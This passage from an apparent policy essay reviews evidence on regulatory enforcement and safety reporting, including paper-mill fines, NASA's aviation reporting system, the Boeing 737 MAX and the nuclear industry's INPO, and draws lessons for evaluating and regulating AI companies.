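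Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, inferred the effect of the 1993 change from the cartels that US prosecutors exposed over 20 years. Easier detection alone would raise the number of discoveries, but if the programme also discouraged firms from forming cartels, discoveries would jump and then fall below their old level because there would be fewer cartels left to find. Miller found this jump and fall. Using a model of how cartels form and collapse, Miller estimated that leniency had raised the rate of detection by 62% and cut the rate of formation by 59%.

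Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and the change applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Miller also measured the effect of adding leniency to a system that already had severe penalties, not the effect of introducing or raising penalties.

An AI company that knows of a fault in its own model usually has no partner in another firm who might report it first, but it does have employees who know about the fault. If the law protected and rewarded employees who reported it, the company might fear that one of them would get to the regulator first, which would give it a similar reason to confess.

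### Volunteering early doubts

None of these studies measures how readily firms volunteer early suspicions of a problem. Researchers can estimate how many required reports are missing and how many violations go undisclosed, because a ministry knows which mills must report and inspectors can find violations that firms didn't admit. They have no comparable way to count suspicions that an engineer mentioned to a colleague but nobody reported. The Audit Policy gave firms no reason to share suspicions, because it rewarded only the disclosure of violations. Aviation has had hazard-reporting schemes for decades, but Toffel and Short noted in 2007 that the main American one had never had a formal national evaluation.

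Early doubts probably matter more for AI than for paper mills. Mill regulators know which pollutants to ask about, but AI evaluators often have to work out which dangers to test for, and the company's own researchers may be the first to notice a new one. A danger may have been present in several generations of models before it is understood well enough to appear on a form.

The findings on required reports and confessions may not apply to early doubts. Inspections probably increased both partly because officials could discover who had stayed silent. Officials would be much less likely to discover a suspicion that nobody had written down, so the threat of an inspection gives a company little extra reason to share it. If sharing it might start an investigation that ends in a fine, the company has a good reason to keep quiet. The claim that penalties reduce disclosure is therefore more plausible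 for early doubts than for the other kinds of sharing, but this is a prediction from theory. Researchers could test it by questioning safety staff in confidence before and after a penalty came into force, and comparing the worries staff described with those that reached the authorities.

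## Whether inspected and fined firms do only the minimum

Bardach and Kagan, in *Going by the Book* (1982), gave the best-known account of how strict enforcement can hold firms to the bare minimum. Their evidence came from interviews. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument against records of pollution, violations and safety checks, and the results only partly support it. Fines on American paper mills led even mills well within legal limits to pollute less, but how a regulator treats firms also seems to matter.

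### Where the claim came from

Bardach and Kagan objected to legalistic enforcement, in which inspectors cite every violation of the written rule, whether or not it endangers anyone. A rule written for a whole country fits some workplaces badly, so an inspector who applies it literally will sometimes make pointless demands. Bardach and Kagan called this "regulatory unreasonableness".

Suppose a rule requires railings 107 centimetres high. A factory's railings are 102 centimetres high, and nobody has ever fallen over them. The factory also has a forklift with worn brakes, which no rule covers. A legalistic inspector fines the factory for the railings and ignores the forklift. The manager decides that the inspector cares more about the rulebook than about safety, replaces the railings and does not repair the brakes. At the next visit, the manager answers only the questions the inspector asks.

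Bardach and Kagan drew on extensive interviews with agency officials and regulated businesses. Interviews can show how resentment develops, but they are poor evidence of how common it is or whether it makes workplaces more dangerous. Managers also have a motive to describe rules they dislike as unreasonable. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, who reviewed their book, suggested that some of what people see as unreasonableness may be unavoidable when pursuing social goals.

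*Going by the Book* recommended flexible enforcement. An inspector might overlook a factory's railing violation if the manager repaired the brakes. This bargain depends on the power to punish, because an inspector who cannot fine the factory for its railings has nothing to offer in return.

### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite set out a procedure for flexible enforcement. The regulator first tries to persuade a firm to fix a problem. If the firm refuses, the regulator escalates to warnings, civil fines and then criminal prosecution, and can finally revoke the firm's licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom.

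They favored starting with persuasion because it is cheap and because punishing a well-meaning firm can destroy its goodwill. But some firms respond only to money, and well-meaning firms may stop trying to comply if they see rivals profit from breaking the rules. The penalties at the top are meant to make the initial persuasion work.

Suppose a company cares only about profit and a repair would cost it €2 million. It will ignore a polite request from an official with no powers. If ignoring the request brings a 60% chance of a €10 million fine, the expected cost of refusing is €6 million, so the company makes the repair as soon as the official asks. Because the company pays no fine and relations stay friendly, an observer might wrongly conclude that the power to fine was unnecessary.

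An evaluator without legal powers could persuade companies to act while a separate regulator held the power to penalize them. The threat of penalties would work only if the regulator learned when a company had ignored the evaluator's advice. A use limit that kept every finding from the regulator would therefore prevent escalation from persuasion to penalties. Responsive regulation, which relies on that escalation, is compatible with separating the two roles only if the evaluator can refer a company to the regulator when it refuses to act.

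### Fines and mills already inside the law

American paper mills are a good test of the minimal-compliance claim because each has a numerical limit on its water pollution and must report its discharges monthly. If the claim were right, mills already below the limit would ignore a fine, or let their pollution rise towards the limit out of resentment.

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large mills to see how fining one mill affected violations across its state. The probability of a violation fell by about 64% in the year after a fine and was still about 27% lower in the second year. If two mills in a hundred broke their limits in a typical month, a single fine would have cut that to fewer than one in the first year.

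Mills that had only seen a neighbour fined responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Fines were rare, so every mill in the state learned something from each one about how tough the regulator was. The size of the fine mattered less, since a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about 1%. Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) examined mills that were already complying. They used data on 251 mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004, and measured both organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water and suspended solids. Regulators issued only 39 relevant fines in that time, averaging about $32,700.

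| | Organic waste | Suspended solids |
|---|---|---|
| Average discharge, as a share of the legal limit | Just under 40% | About 30% |
| Discharge of a mill dirtier than 90% of the others, as a share of the limit | About 75% | About 62% |
| Average fall in the year after a fine on another mill in the state | About 6% | About 8% |

Discharges fell at every level that Shimshack and Ward examined, including among the cleanest quarter of mills, although dirtier mills generally made larger cuts. Mills that could legally have polluted more polluted less after seeing another mill punished.

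Shimshack and Ward compared mills with their own records at other times, because comparing states would have been misleading. The 13 states that issued fines had two to four times as many violations per mill as the 15 that did not, presumably because regulators there had more to punish. A simpler comparison of the years before and after each fine, which left out the fined mill, gave similar results. The effect vanished when they randomly reassigned the fines among mills.

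#### Why a clean mill reacts to a fine

A mill may keep its discharges well below the limit to avoid accidental violations rather than out of goodwill. It treats its waste with living microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and light, so its discharges vary in ways that managers cannot fully control. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the limit.

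Suppose a mill has a limit of 100 units and discharges 60 on average, but exceeds the limit in 2.3% of months. If it cut its average to 55, it would exceed the limit in 1.2% of months. The fine for a violation is €1 million. If the mill expects the regulator to fine one violation in 20, the cut saves it an average of €550 a month in expected fines. If it expects the regulator to fine one in five, the cut saves €2,200 a month. If the cut costs €1,000 a month, the mill will make it only if it expects the higher rate of fines.

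Shimshack and Ward found that mills at greater risk of accidentally exceeding the limit for organic waste reacted more strongly to fines. A mill's risk of exceeding the limit for suspended solids did not explain its reaction. But mills treat both pollutants in the same process, so those at risk of exceeding the organic waste limit also cut their suspended solids as they worked to meet it.

These studies rely on the mills' own reports, so a fine could in principle have led mills to hide violations. Shimshack and Ward checked for this, much as Laplante and Rilstone had in Quebec, and found that reported compliance after a fine was about the same whether or not an inspector was present. Managers could also go to prison for falsifying a report, whereas the company paid the fine for pollution.

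The fines explain changes in how far the mills stayed below their limits, but not why the mills were so far below them in the first place. In *Social License and Environmental Protection* (2004), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton looked for an answer at 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Tighter regulation had brought large improvements at most of them. The remaining differences between mills had more to do with pressure from neighbours and activists and with managers' commitment to environmental protection.

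The effect of enforcement also varies between plants. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why do Plants Comply*, studied air pollution at 116 American mills from 1979 to 1990. Enforcement increased compliance overall, but inspections had less effect on pulp mills than on other mills. Plants that broke water-pollution or worker-safety rules were also more likely to break air-pollution rules, which suggests some plants were badly run in general.

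### What managers say

In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) asked 233 American firms whether they had noticed severe penalties against other companies. Only 42% could identify a prominent case in their own industry that they were asked about. But 89% could recall some penalty against another firm, and 63% said they had taken some action on their own compliance after hearing of one.

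Most of these firms were already complying for other reasons. Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty reminded managers to check that their own systems were working and reassured them that they had not been foolish to spend money on compliance while others broke the rules, but rarely made them more afraid.

This suggests another explanation for the paper-mill results. A manager who reads about a fine elsewhere might inspect the treatment tanks without calculating an expected penalty. Managers like to describe themselves as conscientious, so the survey may understate the role of fear. Whether or not fear was the motive, the punishment prompted extra effort.

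It also helps explain why a small fine could work at a mill but fail at the Haifa day-care centres. Mill managers may have concluded that the regulator was tougher than they had thought, while parents may have concluded that the centre was more lenient.

### Promises made under threat

Goodwill may matter more when a company promises to do something that officials cannot easily observe. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel examined which American factories kept their commitments to find and correct their own violations of air-pollution law.

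Factories were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made those promises in response to an explicit threat of punishment. Surveillance and threats had these opposite associations even though people often treat them as parts of the same tough approach.

This is some of the best evidence for the resentment argument, but it has another explanation. A threat may attract promises from half-hearted firms that would otherwise have promised nothing, which would lower the share of promises kept without any firm becoming resentful. Without a threat, ten firms in a hypothetical group of 100 promise to police themselves, and eight keep the promise. Under a threat, 40 promise and 20 keep it. The share of promises kept falls from 80% to 50%, but 12 more firms police themselves.

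Factories with poor compliance records were also much less likely to keep their promises, which fits what Toffel and Short had found about factories that disclosed their own violations. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a firm's own motivation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The practical lesson for regulators is to monitor firms closely and use threats sparingly, especially towards firms with good records.

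### How regulators treat firms

A regulator can impose the same penalties in a friendly or a hostile way. Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. Cooperative Enforcement*, tested whether the regulator's approach affected how often American chemical plants checked their own compliance with water-pollution law. They sent a survey to 1,003 plants and received complete answers from 215.

The researchers scored each plant from 0 to 7 on how cooperative its relations with the regulator were. A plant received a point for each favourable answer, such as saying that officials always treated it fairly, that it usually dealt with the same official, or that it would always let inspectors in without notice. The researchers then compared these scores with how many times each plant audited itself. The typical plant did one self-audit a year, about one in seven did none, and a few did one every week.

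In the best-fitting statistical model, each extra point was associated with about 24% more audits. Plants that federal inspectors had recently visited carried out fewer audits, and Earnhart and Glicksman suggest that federal inspectors may have come across as heavy-handed. Recent visits by state inspectors made no clear difference. The effect of formal enforcement actions was uncertain, but they were associated with more audits in 2001.

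Only 3% of plants in the survey described their relations with regulators as generally coercive, and only about 2% scored 3 or less, so Earnhart and Glicksman were mostly comparing friendly relations with even friendlier ones. Their results support using penalties politely, but they cannot show what would happen without penalties, because regulators could fine every plant.

The plant could also influence the regulator. A plant that audits itself every week probably has fewer violations to argue about, and so gets on better with officials. Earnhart and Glicksman found no sign of this in their statistical tests, but such tests can miss a good deal in a sample of 215. The number of audits is also an imperfect measure of effort. Earnhart and Glicksman cite earlier research finding that more audits usually improve compliance, but they did not measure pollution themselves.

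In their companion paper, Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) found that good, stable relations went with more frequent audits, but completely fair treatment went with fewer. The second finding fits poorly with the resentment argument, because if unfairness makes firms withdraw effort, fair treatment should go with more audits. Plants that trusted officials to be reasonable may have felt less need to check for violations.

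#### Comparing whole systems

Studies of whole enforcement systems have often found that stricter ones work better. Earnhart and Glicksman describe research by Harrison, who found that paper mills in Canada, where regulators mostly relied on cooperation, complied with water-pollution rules significantly less than mills in the United States. Burby studied state programmes to control soil erosion in American cities and found that the best-performing ones tended to be highly coercive. Andreen found that compliance among large American polluters did not improve while many states were moving towards cooperation.

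None of these comparisons is conclusive, because countries and states differ in many ways besides their enforcement style. But they are evidence against the idea that a gentle system will generally get firms to do more. They are also consistent with the survey of chemical plants if penalties raise the whole industry's performance and good relations encourage extra effort within it.

#### Trust in nursing homes

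A study of Australian nursing homes provides stronger evidence that a regulator's manner matters. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) asked whether homes would exploit or repay inspectors' trust. They found that homes complied better with standards of care after inspections in which managers felt officials had treated them as trustworthy.

Because the improvement came after the inspection, it is less likely that homes had earned the inspectors' trust simply by already complying well. Capable managers might still have both impressed the inspectors and later improved their homes. Braithwaite and Makkai recommended that inspectors try trust first and use tougher measures against homes that abuse it, which is the approach of *Responsive Regulation*.

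Care for elderly people is also a special case, because many nursing home workers chose the job to look after people, and inspectors could appeal to that motive. Safety researchers at an AI company may be more like these workers than like paper mill managers, but the people who decide when to release a model also have to consider investors and competitors.

### Aiming at the measurement

Firms can also do the minimum because the regulator measures the wrong thing. In the United States, many air-pollution monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images and found that the air was significantly dirtier on the other five days.

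The gap was larger when an area was in danger of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more public air-quality warnings on days when the monitors were running, which suggests that they helped arrange the reductions. The result therefore shows both polluters and officials concentrating their efforts on monitored days.

In a hypothetical case, a town's pollution is 10 units on monitored days and 14 on other days, and the limit is an average of 12. The official average is 10, but the true average is about 13.3. A larger fine would give the town more reason to keep pollution low on monitored days, but no reason to reduce it on other days. Monitoring every day, or on unpredictable days, would expose the violation without changing the fine.

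Nursing homes have had the same problem with standards of care. *Regulating Aged Care*, a later book by Braithwaite, Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, compared American, British and Australian homes and found that gaming and "ritualism" were greater obstacles to better care than open defiance of regulators. A ritualistic home follows required procedures without using them to improve care, for example by completing a care plan for every resident that none of the nurses read.

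More detailed rules do not necessarily help. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared nursing home inspections in Australia, which used 31 broad standards, with those in the United States, which used more than 500 detailed ones. The Australian inspectors agreed with each other more in their ratings. Inspectors with hundreds of items to check cannot give all of them proper attention, and homes that must satisfy every item have little time for anything else.

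### Resentment or a bad measure

The factory with the low railings did the minimum both because the manager was annoyed with the inspector and because the rules did not cover the brakes. A more courteous inspector might have persuaded the manager to repair them voluntarily, and a rule requiring safe vehicles would have required the repair regardless of how the manager felt.

If resentment were the main problem, firms would do less beyond the rule after a fine, and a friendlier regulator would get more from them under the same rule. If the main problem were the measure officials used, firms would respond strongly to whatever was checked and neglect the rest, and a better measure would improve their conduct without any change in the penalty.

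On this evidence, bad measures are a more important cause than resentment. Fines led paper mills to go further beyond compliance, which would be unlikely if resentment were widespread. In Zou's study, air quality changed from day to day with the monitoring schedule, much faster than feelings about the regulator could have changed. The American factories that kept injuries out of their logs to avoid an inspection were also responding to what officials checked. When researchers in Gujarat made pollution readings more accurate, plants polluted less, although the Board's powers to punish them had not changed.

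There is some evidence that resentment reduces firms' effort, mainly from nursing homes and from the promises that factories made under threat. Resentment probably matters most for effort that officials cannot see or specify, because there they have to rely on a firm's own motivation. Such effort is also the hardest for researchers to measure, which may partly explain why there is so little evidence for resentment.

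The type of rule affects how useful cooperation is. Earnhart and Glicksman also describe work by Burby and Paterson that compared performance standards, which set a required result, with specification standards, which prescribe equipment or methods. Cooperation improved compliance with performance standards much more than compliance with specification standards. An official's advice is more useful when a firm can choose how to reach the result.

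The distinction also limits what we can infer about AI from the paper mills. Suppose a rule requires a company's safeguards to block at least 95% of attacks in an official test of 200 new attacks. A company whose safeguards block 96% of attacks on average would still fail nearly one test in five by chance. At 98%, it would fail fewer than one in a hundred. The larger the penalty for failing, the more reason the company has to build in a margin, as the mills did. If the rule only listed ten tests to run, the company would not have this reason to run more.

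Separating the evaluator from the regulator could reduce resentment if companies find the evaluator easier to deal with. But separation alone would not fix a list of ten tests that misses an important danger. Somebody would still have to keep changing the tests and make them hard to predict. An evaluator with technical staff may be well placed to do this, whether or not it is part of the regulator.

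## Reporting kept apart from punishment in aviation, nuclear power and cyber security

Governments have sometimes agreed to keep safety reports from the officials who impose penalties. The best-known examples are in aviation, nuclear power and cyber security. In all three, companies and their staff can still face penalties for breaking the rules and must still report some events by law. The systems differ in who receives the reports, who else may see them and what the sender is excused from, so comparing them provides some evidence about which protections matter.

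### How NASA came to collect pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

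The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes US aviation rules and punishes violations, started a reporting scheme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to use a report against the person who sent it. It also waived discipline for everyone involved in a reported incident, unless the incident was an accident or involved a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Pilots did not trust the offer. After six months the FAA had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, and the airline pilots' union told the agency that the reports could not go to the FAA itself. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains some of the distrust. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA had collected reports of near misses under a promise of immunity. It withdrew the promise after about a year, and so few reports then came in that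 it abandoned the scheme. People in aviation also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out some of the data they had supplied.

The FAA then asked NASA to take over. NASA studied human error in flying and had no power to discipline pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to Billings in the system's first quarterly report. An industry witness later told Congress that reports had risen about tenfold. This conflicts with AOPA's account that the earlier scheme had received no reports, but in both accounts reporting rose sharply when NASA took over.

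This is unusually good evidence that separation can increase voluntary disclosure, because the FAA had offered immunity before and pilots had ignored it. Pilots accepted much the same promise once the reports went to a body that had no reason to break it. Other things changed too, however. The FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the database, and most aviation organisations, which had opposed the first scheme, recommended the new one to their members.

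#### Removing the names

NASA designed the system so that it would soon have no names to hand over. When a pilot reports drifting below the assigned altitude, for example, a lawyer with aviation experience first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it with the pilot's name still attached, to the Justice Department for a crime or to the accident investigators for an accident.

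Otherwise the report goes to an analyst, who may telephone the pilot for more detail. In 1979, about one report in six needed a call. The analyst then detaches the strip that carries the pilot's name, stamps it with the date and posts it back. NASA keeps no copy, so the strip serves as the pilot's proof of having reported. The analyst also deletes any other names, companies and aircraft numbers from the text. In the early years NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours, and it destroyed the original report after 45 days. The FAA's official guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

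#### What the immunity covers

Pilots get two kinds of protection, which Reynard calls use immunity and transactional immunity in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Use immunity bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. Transactional immunity spares pilots a penalty even when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, such as from radar.

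In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending transactional immunity. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had been unable to take another 116 that the waiver blocked. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. The congressman who chaired the hearings replied that in 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed. The two sides compromised by narrowing the waiver.

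| | 1976 to mid-1979 | Rules in the FAA's 2021 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved in the incident | Only people who file their own report |
| Deadline for reporting | 5 days | 10 days after the violation, or after the person should have known of it |
| Past record | No condition | No violation found in an enforcement case in the previous five years |
| FAA investigation | Stopped once the FAA learned of a report | Continues, and may end in a formal finding of violation |
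| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent |

Reporting rose after Bond's plan weakened immunity, although critics had warned that it would fall. The system received about 17,000 reports in its first three years or so. By the mid-1990s the total was more than 297,000, so it averaged about 17,500 a year after the change, roughly three times the earlier rate.

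The increase does not show that pilots became more candid. Since 1979 each person has needed a separate report to earn the waiver, so one incident can produce several. Air traffic also grew. By 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and was generally getting more than 10,000 a month. Airlines can now forward copies of reports from their own systems, which also adds to the count. Controllers filed more than 40% of the early reports but only 3% of those in February 2026, by which time they had their own reporting scheme.

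Reynard, who directed the ASRS, thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but that use immunity was essential. Nobody has tested this, because the FAA never carried out Bond's plan to drop the waiver and keep the anonymity. The waiver is valuable to pilots only because the FAA can suspend their licences, so some of the reports depend on the threat of punishment. Under the guidance, filing with NASA does not excuse anyone from other required reports.

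Bond argued that the system told the FAA almost nothing new. In one counterexample, a Las Vegas controller told a pilot flying on a dark night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report and alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at the airport. Because neither pilot had crashed, the danger might have gone unnoticed without their reports.

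The ASRS deals mainly with people who fear for their own licences. A company deciding whether to disclose a fault in its product has more to lose, and removing its name from the report would protect it much less in an industry with few firms. If only five companies build the most capable AI models, a detailed description of an incident could easily reveal which one was involved.

### Denmark's duty to report

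In 2000 the head of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association explained on national television that controllers were not reporting dangerous incidents because they feared punishment, and because the press could obtain their reports and prosecutors could use them. In 2001 parliament passed a law that made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive.

In Denmark, pilots, controllers and mechanics who report an incident within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline for it, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or misuse of drugs or alcohol. People can be fined for failing to report or for revealing who made a report. An employer may still retrain controllers who made a mistake, or take them off certain duties, if safety requires it.

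| | Year before the law took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 | 980 |
| Reports of aircraft coming too close together | 15 | 40–50 |

These figures come from the Danish air traffic service and appear in a guide by GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group. The lower row is a better measure of candour than the rise from 15 to 980, which people usually cite. The regulator had given controllers a long list of events they must now report, including equipment failures and small departures from procedure, so many of the 980 reports probably described things that nobody had expected them to report before. Controllers already reported some cases of aircraft coming too close together, and those reports roughly tripled.

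Pilots' reports could be compared with those made under an older scheme. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, states that they rose by more than 75%. Both results support the claim that fear of punishment had discouraged reporting. They do not show how much immunity, confidentiality and the new duty to report each contributed, because the law introduced all three together.

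Denmark achieved this without an equivalent of NASA. Pilots sent their reports to the civil aviation regulator itself, which the law barred from disclosing them or using them to prosecute. The law also made it an offence to breach this confidentiality. A clear statute may therefore partly substitute for the independent recipient used in the United States. The American regulator had offered immunity in an administrative notice that it could change, and had already withdrawn one such promise.

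### Why accident investigators became independent

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it does not write safety rules or fine airlines. Congress created it in 1966 as an independent agency inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress later moved it out of the department, effective April 1975.

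In *Public Law 93-633* (1975), the U.S. Congress decided that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" of the others, because an investigation may have to conclude that a regulator's rules were poor or that its inspectors missed something. If a department licensed an unsafe aircraft and then investigated its crash, its officials would have a reason to blame the pilot. Congress's reasons had little to do with making companies feel safe.

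The board can summon witnesses and demand documents, so it does not rely on goodwill for its evidence. It is not completely separate from enforcement either, because the 1975 law also gave it the job of hearing appeals from pilots and others whose licences the FAA had suspended or revoked.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions*, the National Transportation Safety Board's own report, which gives the probable cause of an accident, cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the investigators' factual report can. If investigators record that an airline skipped an inspection, and the board concludes that this caused a crash, the victims' families can show that record to a court but have to prove the cause with their own experts.

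The rule keeps the board from becoming a witness for one side, but an airline still has much to fear from the facts it hands over. The NTSB is therefore a good precedent for an evaluator that can criticise the regulator. It is much weaker evidence that companies will speak freely to a separate body, because the board can compel them to answer.

### Southwest Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

Companies can also report their own violations to the FAA. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that does so and corrects the cause pays no civil penalty, much as under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. In this program, the FAA both receives the reports and enforces the rules.

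In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA had required the inspections after part of an Aloha Airlines 737 tore off in flight in 1988. Under FAA rules, Southwest had to ground the aircraft at once. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline let the planes keep flying and encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty. The planes carried about 145,000 passengers on another 1,451 flights in eight days. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

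The disclosure worked, since Southwest told the FAA about the problem the day after it said it had discovered it, but the FAA failed to follow up. It kept accepting similar disclosures without checking that the airline had fixed the cause, and Southwest broke four different safety directives eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008. The airline manager who handled these disclosures had worked for the same FAA inspector until two weeks before taking the job. FAA staff had also left 21 important inspections of the airline undone for at least five years. When one of the agency's inspectors raised concerns, managers took him off oversight duties for five months while they investigated an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated.

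Southwest's co-founder, Herb Kelleher, defended the relationship before Congress, arguing that a totally hostile FAA would make airlines "less forthcoming" about their mistakes, the Star Tribune reported. That may well be true, but a disclosure does little for passengers if it leads to neither a penalty nor a lasting repair. The FAA maintained that disclosure programmes could reveal problems it might otherwise miss, but the inspector general thought the agency relied on them too heavily and was too lenient with airlines. The review proposed that a second official approve each disclosure, that inspectors verify repairs before accepting another disclosure of the same kind, and that former inspectors wait perhaps two years before dealing with the FAA on an airline's behalf.

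After the affair became public, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million* reports that the airline agreed to pay $7.5 million, which would double if it failed to make 13 specified improvements. An FAA spokeswoman told FlightGlobal that these went well beyond the minimum requirements. In this case, a penalty led an airline to promise more safety than the rules required, which we would not expect if penalties push firms toward minimal compliance.

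Oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX failed in a different way. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA had delegated much of the approval of the aircraft to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. In its September 2020 report on the crashes, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that several of these employees knew about the test and that none had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who responded had perceived undue pressure. They depended on the firm they were supposed to check, as did the auditors in Gujarat whom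 factories chose and paid.

Boeing also admitted, in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training airline pilots would need. A full account of MCAS might have led those staff to require simulator training, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. Because the two pilots were trying to avoid that requirement, a use limit that barred only fines would have given them no reason to speak up.

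Congress responded in December 2020 by increasing the legal pressure on companies to disclose. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, with penalties for those that did not, and prohibited companies from interfering with employees who carried out delegated work.

### The nuclear industry's own evaluator

In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate their plants. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, watches people work for about two weeks and then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO gives the rating to the company's chief executive but does not publish it.

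INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Those powers belong to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that keeps its own inspectors at the plants. Operators must notify the NRC of emergencies within an hour and send written reports on a longer list of events within 60 days. INPO's confidential visits supplement these compulsory reports.

A poor rating is still unpleasant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes private meetings at which INPO's head showed chief executives how each of their companies had scored. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums. Executives care about one another's plants because a serious accident at any of them could turn the public against them all, hence Rees's title.

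Embarrassment did not always work. INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric for several years to improve how it ran its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the president and chairman left soon afterwards. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator standing behind it.

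The order of events at Peach Bottom supports that view. INPO knew about the plant's weaknesses long before the NRC acted, which suggests that confidential expert evaluation can find problems early. But the company could ignore the findings until a body with legal powers stepped in. If INPO had been able to refer the company to the NRC once its advice had failed, as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would require, the shutdown might have come sooner. Companies might also have been more guarded with INPO's teams.

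Plants became more reliable in these years. The typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO and the NRC were both pressing operators to improve, and operators also lost electricity sales with every unplanned shutdown. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell from these figures how much INPO contributed.

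#### Sharing reports with the regulator in confidence

INPO also gave the NRC some of its reports on plant incidents, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. The Act exempts confidential commercial information, and the dispute was over what counted as confidential.

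Under the existing test, a government agency could withhold a company's information if releasing it would probably make such information harder to obtain in future or would seriously harm the company's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that companies had to provide. It set an easier test for information they gave voluntarily, which let the agency withhold anything of a kind that the company would not normally release to the public. INPO did not normally publish its reports, so they stayed secret.

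The court reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if the government could not keep it private. Critical Mass objected that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, and that agencies and companies might agree to call reports voluntary to hide them. The majority held that the law did not require an agency to use its power to demand information for the public's benefit. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented, partly because the new test left judges little to check beyond whether a company usually kept such information secret.

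In 2019 the Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, rejecting the need to show competitive harm even for information that companies had been required to provide. The distinction between voluntary and compelled disclosure has mattered less since.

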